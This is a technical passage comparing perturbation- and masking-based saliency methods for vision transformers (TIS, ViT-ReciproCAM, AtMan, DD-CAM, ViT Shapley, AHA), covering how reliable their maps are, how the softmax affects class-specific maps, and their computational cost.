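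The result depended on how the model was trained to classify. In a vision transformer that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token, location was much less clear in the higher layers. TIS could still drop tokens from such a model, but masks made from the activations in those layers would be worse.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues support the assumption for most of the network but dispute it for the last layer. They looked for images that strongly activate single channels in the feed-forward networks of ViT-B/16. One channel in layer 5 responded to gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road it was active on the stones but not on the lizard. Deeper channels also stayed local, and their activation maps roughly segmented the image. In the last layer, however, a channel that responded to shopping carts was active almost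 evenly across the grid of patches.

They then applied the classification head to single patch tokens from the last layer, without further training. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation images was 75.75% on average and 80.16% at the best position in the grid, compared with 84.20% for the normal model. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last layer works like a learned average and leaves roughly the same information in every token.

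Raghu and colleagues had found the opposite, that classifiers trained on single patch tokens did poorly in the higher layers of a model with a class token. Differences between the experiments could have affected the results. Raghu and colleagues used ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, and trained new classifiers on ten images per class, while Ghiasi and colleagues reused the original head.

A token can contain the class of the whole image and still keep traces of its own patch. Schaffer and colleagues provide evidence for this in the last layer of ViT-B/16. When they decoded its patch tokens with the classification head, the object's patches scored higher on average than the background in 93.8% of images, which would be hard to explain if the last layer had made all the tokens the same. Only 768 of the 9,216 columns in $A$ come from this layer, so TIS would still have 8,448 others even if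 Ghiasi and colleagues were entirely right. The dispute matters more for ViT-CX, which normally takes all its masks from the last layer of ViT-B.

The inverted maps that Schaffer and colleagues found in some models are less of a threat to TIS than they may seem. Training alone can cause the inversion. In a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights whose surroundings also have a low loss, the object's patches scored higher in only 6.4% of images. They also proved that a toy one-layer transformer can produce identical class scores whether its patch tokens decode correctly, in reverse or, in the limit, without any useful pattern.

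TIS needs activations that differ between parts of the image, but it doesn't decode the tokens. An inverted map separates object from background as well as a correct one. If a channel changes sign, the 98 highest patches become the 98 lowest, and the mask becomes its complement, which is still informative.

The artifact tokens mentioned earlier, which act as registers, could do more damage. Darcet and colleagues, whom Schaffer and colleagues cite, found that such tokens tend to lie in the background and have unusually large activations. K-means squares differences, so a patch whose activations are ten times as large can count a hundred times as much in the clustering. If such a token also has high values in the same channels as the object, TIS will often keep the background patch and the object together. The background patch would then share the object's high score without contributing to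 it.

Patch tokens in deep layers may also have little effect on the final prediction. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) examines DINOv2, a family of vision transformers first trained without labels. In the larger DINOv2 models, the class token's own residual connection disconnects the output from the patch tokens. Masks made from the last layers of such a model could follow patterns that no longer affect the predicted class.

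This doesn't make the class scores in step 5 wrong, because each masked run starts from the original tokens. But poor activations lead to poor groupings, and in the worst case TIS's 1,024 masks are no better than arbitrary ones. A simple way to check is to draw the same number of random masks with 98 patches each and compare how much the class scores vary. If the activation masks don't produce a wider spread, they probably don't separate important patches from unimportant ones any better than chance.

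### The kite and the bald eagle

The earlier "kite" map highlighted the background because the model classified the image as a bald eagle (0.998, against 0.0004 for kite). Englebert and colleagues saw the same behaviour in multiple images, and it was stronger when the model's prediction conflicted more strongly with the label.

The softmax can cause this even if the bird looks somewhat like a kite to the model. Suppose the other 998 classes share the remaining probability of 0.0016. A mask hides the bird, which lowers the logit for "bald eagle" by 8 and the logit for "kite" by 2, and leaves the others unchanged. The new probability of "kite" is

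$$\frac{0.0004\,e^{-2}}{0.998\,e^{-8} + 0.0004\,e^{-2} + 0.0016} \approx 0.027 .$$

The evidence for "kite" has weakened, but the probability of "kite" is 68 times as high because the evidence for "bald eagle" has weakened much more. TIS therefore gives the background mask a far greater weight than a mask that shows the bird.

In general, if $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, then

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_k e^{z_k} .$$

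When one class $t$ dominates, the last term is close to $z_t$, so $\log p_c$ is roughly $z_c - z_t$. A map for an unlikely class $c$ therefore mostly shows which patches raise the score of $c$ relative to $t$, not which patches resemble $c$.

Using the logit $z_c$ as the score avoids this but makes the map less class-specific, as mentioned earlier. This loss is plausible because the features of a bird can raise the logits of many bird classes at once. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar effect with Score-CAM on a photograph of a dog and a cat, where the map for "tiger cat" covered both animals with logits but only the cat with softmax probabilities.

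Another of their examples shows that a low probability doesn't always make the map highlight the background. The convolutional network VGG16 gave one image a probability of 49.6% for "bull mastiff" and only 0.2% for "tiger cat", yet Score-CAM's map for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat. The evidence for the two classes was in different parts of that photograph, so a mask could hide the dog and leave the cat visible. In the kite photograph, both classes depend on the same bird, so any mask that removes the evidence for "bald eagle" also removes the evidence for "kite".

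Englebert and colleagues interpret the kite map as proof of TIS's strong class specificity. The maps do differ by class, but some of that difference is built into the arithmetic. The probabilities from each run sum to 1, so the TIS scores of any patch also sum to 1 over all classes:

$$\sum_c \mathrm{TIS}_c(j) = \frac{\sum_i M_i(j) \sum_c s_{i,c}}{\sum_i M_i(j)} = 1 ,$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ with mask $i$. If a patch has a high score for "bald eagle", the other classes have less to share. In a model with only two classes, one map is always the exact reverse of the other, whatever the model has learned. The kite result is therefore weak evidence of class specificity. An image with two objects is a better test, because each map then has to find its own object.

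The probability is a sensible score for the predicted class, since it measures what the model's answer depends on. The logit is more useful for finding what made the bird look like a kite at all, even if its map also highlights features that other birds share.

Maps for unlikely classes are also less reliable because a few masks can dominate them. If 1,000 masks give "kite" a probability of 0.0004 and 24 give it 0.05, those 24 masks account for three quarters of the total. Once rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the "kite" map looks as definite as the map for "bald eagle". Reporting the original range of scores next to the map would show the difference.

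## Masking inside the network, searching for small patch sets, and training an explainer

TIS runs the model 1,024 times to explain each image. Some methods avoid most of this work by masking tokens near the output, so only the last layer has to run again. Others search for a small set of tokens that is enough to preserve the prediction, or train a second network to produce a map in one pass.

### Masking at the last layer

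Byun and Lee (2023), in *ViT-ReciproCAM*, run the image through the model once and store the tokens at the start of the last layer, just after LayerNorm, a step that standardizes each token before self-attention. They then make 196 copies of these tokens, one for each patch. Each copy keeps the class token and a 3 by 3 neighbourhood around its patch, with weights that are highest in the centre, and sets every other token to zero. If $G$ is the network up to this point, $H$ the rest of it, $X$ the image and $M_n$ the mask for patch $n$, the patch's score for class $c$ is

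$$y_n = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl( H( G(X) \odot M_n ) \bigr)_c .$$

This is occlusion in reverse, because each run shows the model one neighbourhood instead of hiding it.

The 196 masked runs cover only one of ViT-Base's 12 layers, so they take about as much computation as 16 full runs. Computing a map for DeiT-Base took 88 milliseconds on one graphics card. The method requires no training. It needs access to activations and a way to restart the model from its last layer, but no gradients or attention weights. Byun and Lee point out that it can therefore be used in deployment software that can only run a model forwards.

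ViT-ReciproCAM evaluated its maps with ADCC, the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 minus complexity and 1 minus average drop. Coherency measures whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the image masked by the map, complexity is the amount of the image that the map highlights, and average drop is the loss of confidence when the map masks the image. On DeiT-Base, ViT-ReciproCAM scored 69.1, compared with 64.5 for the relevance method by Chefer and colleagues. A version that kept one token at a time, rather than a larger neighbourhood, scored 59.0. Using the neighbourhood raised coherency from 70.2 to 88.6, and part of its benefit is probably smoothing, which makes neighbouring patches score alike.

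A zeroed token still receives attention, as a blacked-out patch does. Suppose the class token's attention score is 2 for itself and for each of nine kept patches, and 0 for each of the 187 zeroed ones. The zeroed tokens then receive 187 / (10e² + 187) = 72% of the attention and the nine patches 25%. If the program dropped the zeroed tokens instead, the nine patches would receive 90%. Tokens can be dropped at this depth just as they can at the input, which avoids the problem.

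### What a late mask cannot undo

A more basic problem with masking at the last layer is that the tokens have already exchanged information eleven times. Suppose one patch supplies all the evidence for the class, and by the last layer 60% of it has moved to the class token, 30% is still in the patch's own token, and 10% has moved to the token of a patch of sky. If the effects are additive, removing the original patch's token lowers the score by 0.3 and removing the sky token lowers it by 0.1. At the input, removing the original patch would have lowered the score by 1, and removing the sky would have changed nothing.

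A late mask therefore measures which tokens the last attention step still uses, which can differ from the parts of the image the prediction depends on. The two agree best when tokens keep mostly local content, as Raghu and colleagues found they do in ViT-B/16. The mismatch is greatest when a background token acts as a register, because the map would then highlight background for what the model stored in that token.

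The class token complicates masking because it has accumulated information from the patches since the first layer, and ViT-ReciproCAM leaves it unmasked in every run. When Byun and Lee zeroed it too, ADCC with one-token masks rose from 59.0 to 67.1 on DeiT-Base but fell from 58.6 to 48.0 on DeiT-Small. With 3 by 3 masks, ADCC changed by less than one point on either model. Zeroing the token doesn't remove the information it has already accumulated, because the mask is applied after LayerNorm and the residual connection carries the token's earlier state around the mask.

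### Weakening attention in every layer

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, intervene in all layers instead of the last one. They leave every token in the sequence and weaken the attention that the others pay to it. Let $e_{lk}$ be the attention score of token $l$ for token $k$ before the softmax. To test token $j$, AtMan replaces it in every layer and head with

$$\tilde{e}_{lk} = (1 - f\, s_{jk})\, e_{lk} ,$$

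where $f = 0.9$ and $s_{jk}$ is the cosine similarity between tokens $j$ and $k$ at the embedding layer, or 0 if the similarity is below 0.7. A token has a similarity of 1 with itself, so its own scores shrink to a tenth. A token with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28% of its scores. The importance of token $j$ is the resulting rise in the model's cross-entropy loss for the target.

Suppressing similar tokens together remedies occlusion's weakness with redundant evidence. If five patches show the same black fur, AtMan weakens all five at once. But patches that look alike then get similar scores even if the model relies on only one of them.

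Because the suppression starts in the first layer, it also limits how much of a token's content reaches the others, which a mask at the last layer can't do. But the suppression is incomplete, and it can even increase attention to a token, because multiplying a negative score by 0.1 raises it. Suppose a token attends to three others with scores of 2, 0 and −2, which give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Suppressing the first lowers its weight to 0.52, but suppressing the third raises its weight to 0.09. Setting the score to minus infinity would avoid this, but Deiseroth and colleagues report that masking tokens entirely did not give satisfactory results in their models.

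Most of AtMan's image tests used MAGMA, a model that continues a text about an image, with the prompt "This is a picture of". On 27,871 images from OpenImages, AtMan's maps overlapped with the outlines of the named objects with a mean average precision of 65.5, compared with 58.3 for the method by Chefer and colleagues and 60.5 for Integrated Gradients. This overlap measures localization, not faithfulness. None of the models tested was an image classifier, so the results also don't show how AtMan would do on a ViT trained on ImageNet.

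AtMan needs one full run per token, since changing the first layer makes the stored results of later layers useless. For the 144 image tokens in MAGMA, this took one to three seconds, roughly ten times as long as the gradient-based method. But AtMan used only about as much memory as an ordinary forward pass, while the gradient-based method needed more than twice that and ran out of memory on a 34-billion-parameter model with 80 gigabytes available. AtMan requires no training, but it must be able to edit attention scores in every layer.

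### Halving the token set

Another way to use fewer runs is to stop scoring every patch. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of tokens that preserves the model's top class by itself. It uses delta debugging, a method from software engineering that programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash.

The search works on the 196 patch tokens at the input to the last layer and always keeps the class token. It splits the current set into two groups and tries zeroing each group. If the top class stays the same, the search discards that group and starts again with two groups. If it can't discard any group, it doubles the number of groups, up to one per token. It stops when it has tried each remaining token separately and can't remove any.

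Khadka and colleagues illustrate this with eight tokens, of which the model needs tokens 2 and 4:

| Current set | Groups | Removals tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | 1–4, then 5–8 | 5–8 can go |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1–2, then 3–4 | neither can go |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 can go |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2–3, then 4 | neither can go |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2, then 3 | 3 can go |
| 2, 4 | 2 | 2, then 4 | neither can go, so the search ends |

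This takes 11 tests. Testing each of the eight tokens once, and discarding every token the model could do without, would have found the same set in eight. Halving saves tests on a full grid, where one successful test can discard 98 tokens. Tokens also interact through self-attention, so a token that seemed necessary early on may become dispensable once others are gone. A single pass would miss this, but delta debugging tests every remaining token again. The number of tests grows roughly as $n \log n$ for $n$ tokens in favourable cases and as $n^2$ in the worst case.

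DD-CAM then removes each token in the final set once more and measures the drop in the predicted class's logit. These drops, scaled to sum to 1, are the weights for the saliency map.

### A minimal set is not the smallest set

The final set is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single token from it changes the top class, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set. Suppose that in the same eight-token image the prediction survives if token 1 is present, or if tokens 5 and 6 are both present. The search first removes tokens 1 to 4, and the prediction survives because 5 and 6 remain. It then discards 7 and 8 and returns {5, 6}, although token 1 would have been enough. If the search had started by removing tokens 5 to 8, it would have returned {1}. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Khadka and colleagues say that they return one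 1-minimal set out of possibly many.

A dark patch in a DD-CAM map can still contain good evidence for the class, because the map shows one sufficient reason for the prediction and leaves out the alternatives. Shapley values would divide the credit among these reasons.

The criterion also allows confidence to drop sharply. The search would continue even if the probability of "sheep" fell from 0.95 to 0.10, as long as no other class became more probable. The search therefore tends to stop close to the point where the prediction changes, which helps explain why every remaining token seems essential.

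Khadka and colleagues tested DD-CAM on ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 with 2,000 ImageNet images. Averaged over the two models, its maps had an average drop of 0.083, compared with 0.138 for ViT-ReciproCAM and 0.153 for Score-CAM. They also covered far less of the image than ViT-ReciproCAM's, with a complexity of 0.20 compared with 0.54. Score-CAM had a slightly higher reported ADCC, 0.810 compared with 0.799. That lead is doubtful, because combining each method's three component averages directly would give an ADCC of 0.90 for DD-CAM and 0.80 for Score-CAM. DD-CAM also located disease in chest X-rays better than the other methods tested, but that experiment used a convolutional network.

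DD-CAM took 1.9 seconds on average to make a map for the two transformers, compared with 0.07 seconds for ViT-ReciproCAM and 4.1 seconds for Score-CAM. Like ViT-ReciproCAM, it needs internal activations but no gradients or training.

It also shares the problems of late masking. Khadka and colleagues call zero a natural reference value that represents the absence of activation, but in a transformer a zeroed token still receives attention, as in the example above. And if the class token has already gathered enough evidence, the prediction could survive with no patch tokens at all, and the search result would then depend on the order in which tokens were removed. Zeroing all 196 patch tokens once would reveal such cases. Delta debugging could also drop tokens at the input, which would remove the patches completely, but each test would then run all 12 layers instead of one.

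### Training a network to predict Shapley values

Trained explainers do most of their computation in advance. They learn from many masked runs on a large set of images, then produce a map for a new image in one pass. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to train such a network to estimate Shapley values, which average a patch's marginal contribution over patch sets of all sizes. Covert and colleagues adapted this method to vision transformers as ViT Shapley.

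The obvious way to train the explainer would be to compute exact Shapley values for many images and teach a network to reproduce them. Covert, Kim and colleagues, in *Stochastic Amortization*, note that exact labels are often infeasible for this kind of training. ViT Shapley doesn't need them. It first fine-tunes a copy of the classifier to cope with missing patches, as described earlier, and uses that copy to compute $u(S)$. It then trains the explainer, whose output $\phi_j$ for patch $j$ depends on the image $x$, the class $c$ and the network's parameters $\theta$, to minimize

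$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\; \mathbb{E}_{S} \Bigl[ \bigl( u(S) - u(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{j \in S} \phi_j \bigr)^2 \Bigr]$$

under the efficiency constraint

$$\sum_{j \in D} \phi_j = u(D) - u(\varnothing) .$$

Training draws each set $S$ with probability proportional to $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|-1)!$, which is KernelSHAP's weighting in another form. KernelSHAP solves this regression from scratch for every image, while ViT Shapley trains one network to give the solution for all images.

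For example, the fine-tuned copy might give a four-patch image a class score of 0.95 with every patch visible and 0.05 with none visible, so the patch values must sum to 0.90. If the network outputs 0.4, 0.3, 0.0 and 0.1, which sum to 0.8, spreading the missing 0.1 evenly gives 0.425, 0.325, 0.025 and 0.125. The training step then draws a set of patches. If it draws the first and third, the predicted score is 0.05 + 0.425 + 0.025 = 0.50. If the copy's actual score for that set is 0.60, the squared error is 0.01, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. Spreading the correction evenly never changes the ranking of the patches, so the constraint affects the size of the values and the training more than the look of the map.

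Covert and colleagues proved that the loss limits the estimation error. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would achieve, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi_{\text{predicted}} - \phi_{\text{exact}} \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2 H_{n-1} \bigl( \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^* \bigr)} ,$$

where $H_{n-1} = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(n-1)$, or about 5.85 for 196 patches. The theorem justifies the training method, but it is a weak guarantee for a finished map. If the loss is 0.001 above its optimum, the bound is 0.108. A map that divides a total of 1 equally among 196 patches has a length of only 0.071, so the permitted error would be larger than the whole map. The bound also covers an average over images, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is normally unknown.

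The accuracy results are more persuasive. ViT Shapley's estimates were about as accurate as those KernelSHAP produced after running the model 120,000 times on one image. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, ViT Shapley had a deletion score of 0.691 (lower is better) against 0.860 for RISE, and an insertion score of 0.985 (higher is better) against 0.977. On X-rays of bones and joints, the deletion scores were 0.307 for ViT Shapley and 0.573 for RISE.

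ViT Shapley did particularly well on classes other than the correct one. Its insertion score averaged 0.093 over these classes in ImageNette, compared with 0.023 for RISE. Many of the other methods produced nearly the same map for every class.

These deletion and insertion scores come from the same fine-tuned copy used to train the explainer, which could favour ViT Shapley. Covert and colleagues also removed patches in order of importance and measured accuracy with a separately trained classifier. Accuracy still fell fastest when they followed ViT Shapley's ranking.

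ViT Shapley needs a training set and two rounds of fine-tuning for each classifier. Covert and colleagues found that the explainer must start from a pretrained transformer to learn well. Once trained, the explainer gives estimates for all classes in a single pass and can run without access to the classifier. Training doesn't send gradients through the original classifier either, because the copy can learn from the classifier's predictions on complete images.

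### Learned gates

*Vision DiffMask* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) has nearly the same goal as DD-CAM, a small set of patches that preserves the prediction, but learns to predict the set instead of searching for it. It attaches small trainable networks, called gates, to the hidden layers of a frozen transformer. The gates decide which patches of the input to keep. If $\hat{x}$ is the image with the other patches masked, training aims for

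$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of patches kept}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl( f(x) \,\|\, f(\hat{x}) \bigr) \le m ,$$

where $m$ is a tolerance. This is stricter than DD-CAM's criterion, because all the class probabilities have to stay close to the original and not just the top label. The gates use hidden states in which information has already mixed, but training tests their choice on the input itself, so a gate that keeps the wrong patch pays for it in the loss.

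The gates need the classifier's activations for every new image, and training them requires gradients through the classifier. After training, producing a map takes about as much computation as running the model once.

*Learning to Explain* (LTX) pretrains a separate explainer on many images and then fine-tunes it on each image to be explained. Both stages compare the classifier's prediction on the masked image with its prediction on the original. Fine-tuning makes the map less dependent on what the explainer learned from other images, but each map then requires several forward and backward passes in addition to the initial training.

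### Training directly on deletion and insertion

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer directly on the tests used to evaluate saliency maps. Their method, AHA, minimizes the deletion score minus the insertion score. Both scores depend only on how the pixels are ranked by saliency. A small change in a saliency value usually leaves the ranking unchanged and otherwise swaps pixels abruptly, so the scores give no useful gradient for training.

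AHA therefore replaces the hard ranking with a soft one. It divides the map into $n$ regions, gives rank $r$ the target value $p_r = (n - r + 1)/n$, and compares every region's score $a_i$ with every target:

$$L_{ir} = -(a_i - p_r)^2 .$$

It adds random noise to these values, divides them by a temperature $\tau$, exponentiates them, and rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to about 1. Entry $(i, r)$ is then the degree to which region $i$ holds rank $r$. Adding up each region's entries for the first $k$ ranks gives a soft mask of the top $k$ regions.

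With two regions, the targets are 1 and 0.5. When $\tau$ is 0.1 and there is no noise, region scores of 0.9 and 0.6 produce a top-1 mask that contains 82% of the first region and 18% of the second. Scores of 0.78 and 0.72 produce one that contains 57% and 43%. Clear differences between region scores make the masks sharper, which can improve the deletion and insertion scores, so training favors maps that separate important regions from the rest.

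In the explainer, a frozen DINOv3 model, which is a large vision transformer, supplies general image features, and a trainable decoder turns them into a map for a chosen class. For each training image, AHA picks a random grid of between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 regions and tests 16 points on each curve. An optional refinement updates the decoder for a few gradient steps on the image being explained.

Schinagl and colleagues compared AHA with other methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using ViT-B/16 and averaging over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. One of the baselines, Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), searches for the best order of patches separately for each image. The results for the predicted class were:

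| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.396 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 |

In one pass, AHA does slightly better than TIS on deletion but worse on insertion and on the difference between the two scores. This is a good result for TIS, which is not trained on either score. AHA leads on all three only after refinement, which backpropagates through the classifier.

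A single-pass map takes 0.016 seconds and a refined one takes 0.55 seconds. Training for ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that single-pass AHA becomes faster overall than TIS after about 14,000 maps, and faster than MDA after about 1,200. They use elapsed training time, and counting the time on all four cards would raise the first figure to about 56,000. Training an explainer is therefore more likely to be worthwhile for a service that explains every prediction than for someone who wants to understand a few hundred.

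AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects closely, and Schinagl and colleagues present this as an advantage over patch-level methods. But the smallest regions in training were 8 pixels wide, so training never directly tested most of the finer detail. The sharp edges may come largely from the object boundaries DINOv3 has learned, whether or not the classifier uses those edges.

### A second network to trust

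An objection to every trained explainer is that it is itself an opaque network, so its maps also need explaining. The explainer could learn where objects of each class usually are and highlight a sheep even when the classifier relied on the background to label the image "sheep".

Covert and colleagues acknowledge that ViT Shapley can't guarantee exact Shapley values, but say that no approximation algorithm can. This is fair as far as accuracy goes, but with random masks, users can reduce the error with more runs and detect it by changing the seed. A trained explainer returns the same answer every time, so rerunning it does neither. Its errors may also be largest on unusual images, which are often the ones people most want explained.

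AHA's explainer receives the image and the class but nothing from the classifier, so without refinement it would produce the same map if the classifier were replaced. Schinagl and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it classified all the sunglasses images with the circle correctly. The explainer, trained on the original model, highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. Over five refinement steps, the map shifted towards the circle. The experiment supports their claim that refinement can uncover spurious cues, but it also shows that single-pass maps can mislead when the classifier has changed since the explainer was trained.

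They also trained an explainer for ViT-B/32 and used it on ViT-B/16. On correctly classified images, insertion minus deletion was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained on ViT-B/16. They suggest that accurate models tend to rely on similar evidence. Alternatively, much of the score may come from finding the object, which an explainer can do with little information about the particular classifier.

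AHA trains on the scores used in the main comparison, so Schinagl and colleagues added tests that it didn't train on. One was ROAD, which fills removed regions by noisy interpolation so that the shape of the gap reveals less information. On ROAD's combined score, AHA had 0.555, TIS 0.543 and ViT-CX 0.463. AHA therefore kept most of its advantage over ViT-CX, but its lead over TIS was small. AHA also matched object outlines better than TIS on ViT-B/32, but this is weaker evidence of faithfulness because the outlines could come from DINOv3.

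A user can check a trained explainer on the image at hand without understanding how it works. For ViT Shapley, the user can run the fine-tuned copy on random sets of patches and compare its scores with the sums the explainer predicts. For a map that only ranks patches, the user can drop the top-ranked ones and run the classifier again to see whether the prediction depends on them. Both checks need only a few dozen runs and test the map against the model instead of relying on the explainer's average performance.

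## What the maps cost, and what fewer masks or tokens lose

The compute a masking method needs is roughly the number of model runs times the compute per run. TIS reduces both compared with RISE, using 1,024 masks instead of 4,000 and processing only half of the patches in each masked run.

### The cost of one run

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiply-adds, in which the program multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. For $N$ tokens of length $D$, counting the class token, each layer needs:

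- $3ND^2$ multiply-adds to compute the queries, keys and values
- $ND^2$ to combine the outputs of the attention heads
- $8ND^2$ for the feed-forward network, which expands each token to $4D$ numbers and shrinks it again
- $N^2D$ to compare every query with every key, and another $N^2D$ to add up the weighted values

The total per layer is

$$12ND^2 + 2N^2D .$$

ViT-Base has 12 layers and $D = 768$. It takes 17.4 billion multiply-adds to run on all 197 tokens and 8.6 billion to run on 99, so halving the number of patches roughly halves the computation.

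People often describe self-attention as quadratic in the number of tokens, which might suggest that half the tokens should take a quarter of the computation. But only the second term is quadratic, and at this image size it makes up 4% of the total. The two terms are equal when $N = 6D$, which for ViT-Base is 4,608 tokens, or an image about 1,090 pixels wide. The saving from dropping half the patches grows with the image:

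| Image width in pixels | Patches | Full run (billion multiply-adds) | Run on half the patches | Half run as share of full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 196 | 17.4 | 8.6 | 49% |
| 384 | 576 | 55.1 | 26.1 | 47% |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 657 | 251 | 38% |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 6,340 | 1,933 | 30% |

*Token Selective Attention for Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) says these models are hard to run on high-resolution images because computation and memory grow quadratically with the number of tokens. Token dropping helps most on such images, but only relative to a full run, which takes far more computation than on a smaller image. With 1,024 masks, a TIS map of an image 1,024 pixels wide would take about 29 times as much computation as one of a standard image. There would also be 4,096 patches to rank, so the map might need more masks.

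Tokens can also be dropped to save memory and computation during training. *PatchDropout* drops a random share of the image tokens after adding the position embeddings.

### Checking the formula

Buratti and colleagues counted 17,809 GFLOPs (billions of floating-point operations) for one TIS map on ViT-Base and 140,927 for one RISE map. If a multiply-add counts as two operations, the formula gives 17,626 for TIS (one full run plus 1,024 half runs) and 139,580 for RISE (4,000 full runs). Both results are within about 1% of the reported counts.

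TIS also has to cluster the activation maps with K-means. Each iteration compares 9,216 columns of 196 numbers with 1,024 centroids, which takes 1.8 billion multiply-adds, about a fifth of one masked run. A hundred iterations would add 2% to the total computation.

Operation counts don't translate directly into time, so the next table also lists measured times. Englebert and colleagues timed the methods in their supplement on an RTX 3070 graphics card, and Schinagl and colleagues used the faster RTX 4090 with ViT-B/16. Chefer and colleagues' later method, from 2021, combines attention weights with their gradients and works on a wider range of transformers than their first method.

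| Method | RTX 3070, seconds | RTX 4090, seconds | GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 15.42 | – | 140,927 |
| TIS, 1,024 masks | 2.05 | 1.17 | 17,809 |
| ViT-CX | 0.81 | 0.86 | 4,919 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 0.54 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.25 | – |
| Chefer and colleagues' later method | 0.05 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.014 | – |

On the RTX 3070, TIS took 2.0 milliseconds per mask and RISE took 3.9. Dropping tokens cut the time per mask to 52% of RISE's, close to the predicted 49%.

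TIS was 7.5 times faster than RISE. Most of the speedup came from using fewer masks (a factor of 3.9) rather than from the shorter sequences that token dropping produces (a factor of 1.9). With 1,024 masks, RISE would take only about 4 seconds, but these timings don't show whether its random masks would still give a good map with so few runs.

### Time outside the model

ViT-CX needs about a quarter as many operations as TIS, but it took three quarters as long on the RTX 4090. It was also no faster on that card than on the RTX 3070, while TIS and Integrated Gradients sped up considerably. This suggests that ViT-CX spends most of its time on something other than running the model, perhaps clustering its masks.

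Schinagl and colleagues' results for ViT-B/32 support this explanation. This model has the same layers as ViT-B/16 but cuts the image into only 49 patches, so each run takes about a quarter of the computation. TIS's time fell from 1.17 to 0.42 seconds, while ViT-CX's fell only from 0.86 to 0.76. TIS was faster on ViT-B/32 even though it runs the model many more times. A better implementation of ViT-CX might therefore save more time than further reducing the number of masks.

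Results for MUTEX, another perturbation-based method, suggest that TIS could use far fewer runs. MUTEX makes its masks by treating the attention matrices as a network with several layers. In Buratti and colleagues' tests, it took 1,003 GFLOPs, about as much computation as 28 full runs and 18 times less than TIS. On ViT-Base, with the mean colour as the fill value, its insertion score minus deletion score was 0.43, compared with 0.42 for TIS.

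### What a backward pass costs

A gradient-based method takes more time per run than a masking method, but it needs far fewer runs. *There is More to Attention* cites the usual estimate that a backward pass through a vision transformer takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. This is because the forward pass through a linear layer multiplies the tokens by one matrix, while the backward pass during training needs two products of the same size, one for the gradient of the layer's input and one for the gradient of its weights.

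Computing a saliency map doesn't require the gradients with respect to the weights, and a program that skips them can do the backward pass with about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Buratti and colleagues' count for AttnLRP, which propagates relevance backward through the attention layers, fits this lower figure. AttnLRP needed 67 GFLOPs for both passes together, or 1.9 times a full forward run.

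Englebert and colleagues' timings are closer to the usual estimate. Their Integrated Gradients map used 50 steps of 10.4 milliseconds, each with a forward and a backward pass. Each step took 2.7 times as long as a RISE mask, which needs only a forward pass, so the backward pass took about 1.7 times as long as the forward one.

The backward pass also needs more memory. In a forward run, the program can discard a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has its input. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order, so the program has to keep many of these values until the pass reaches their layer. For ViT-Base, each layer produces roughly 16 vectors of length 768 per token, plus 12 attention matrices. Over 12 layers this comes to about 35 million numbers, or up to 140 megabytes per image at four bytes per number. Processing 50 steps of Integrated Gradients as one batch could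 take about 7 gigabytes.

TIS also stores the patch tokens from every layer, but only for the first run and only one vector per token per layer, which takes about 7 megabytes. The masked runs need no stored values, and the program can process them in smaller batches if memory is short. Integrated Gradients can use smaller batches too, but even with a batch of one, it has to store the values for a whole backward pass. This matters more for large models, as in AtMan's tests, where the gradient-based method ran out of memory.

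The running time also depends on how many classes the user wants to explain. TIS can reuse its masked runs for every class, while gradient-based methods need a new backward pass for each. Based on the RTX 3070 times, TIS would still take about 2 seconds to make maps for ten classes. Integrated Gradients would take between 3.5 and 5 seconds, depending on whether the program reuses the forward passes. Chefer and colleagues' later method would still be faster than both, taking at most half a second.

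### Fewer masks lose little

For ViT, Englebert and colleagues varied the number of masks and the share of patches kept. The table adds the compute each setting needs, calculated with the formula above. Insertion minus deletion uses the mean colour as the baseline, and higher is better for both measures.

| Masks | Patches kept | Trillion multiply-adds | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game |
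|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 50% | 17.6 | 0.43 | 0.824 |
| 1,024 | 50% | 8.8 | 0.42 | 0.823 |
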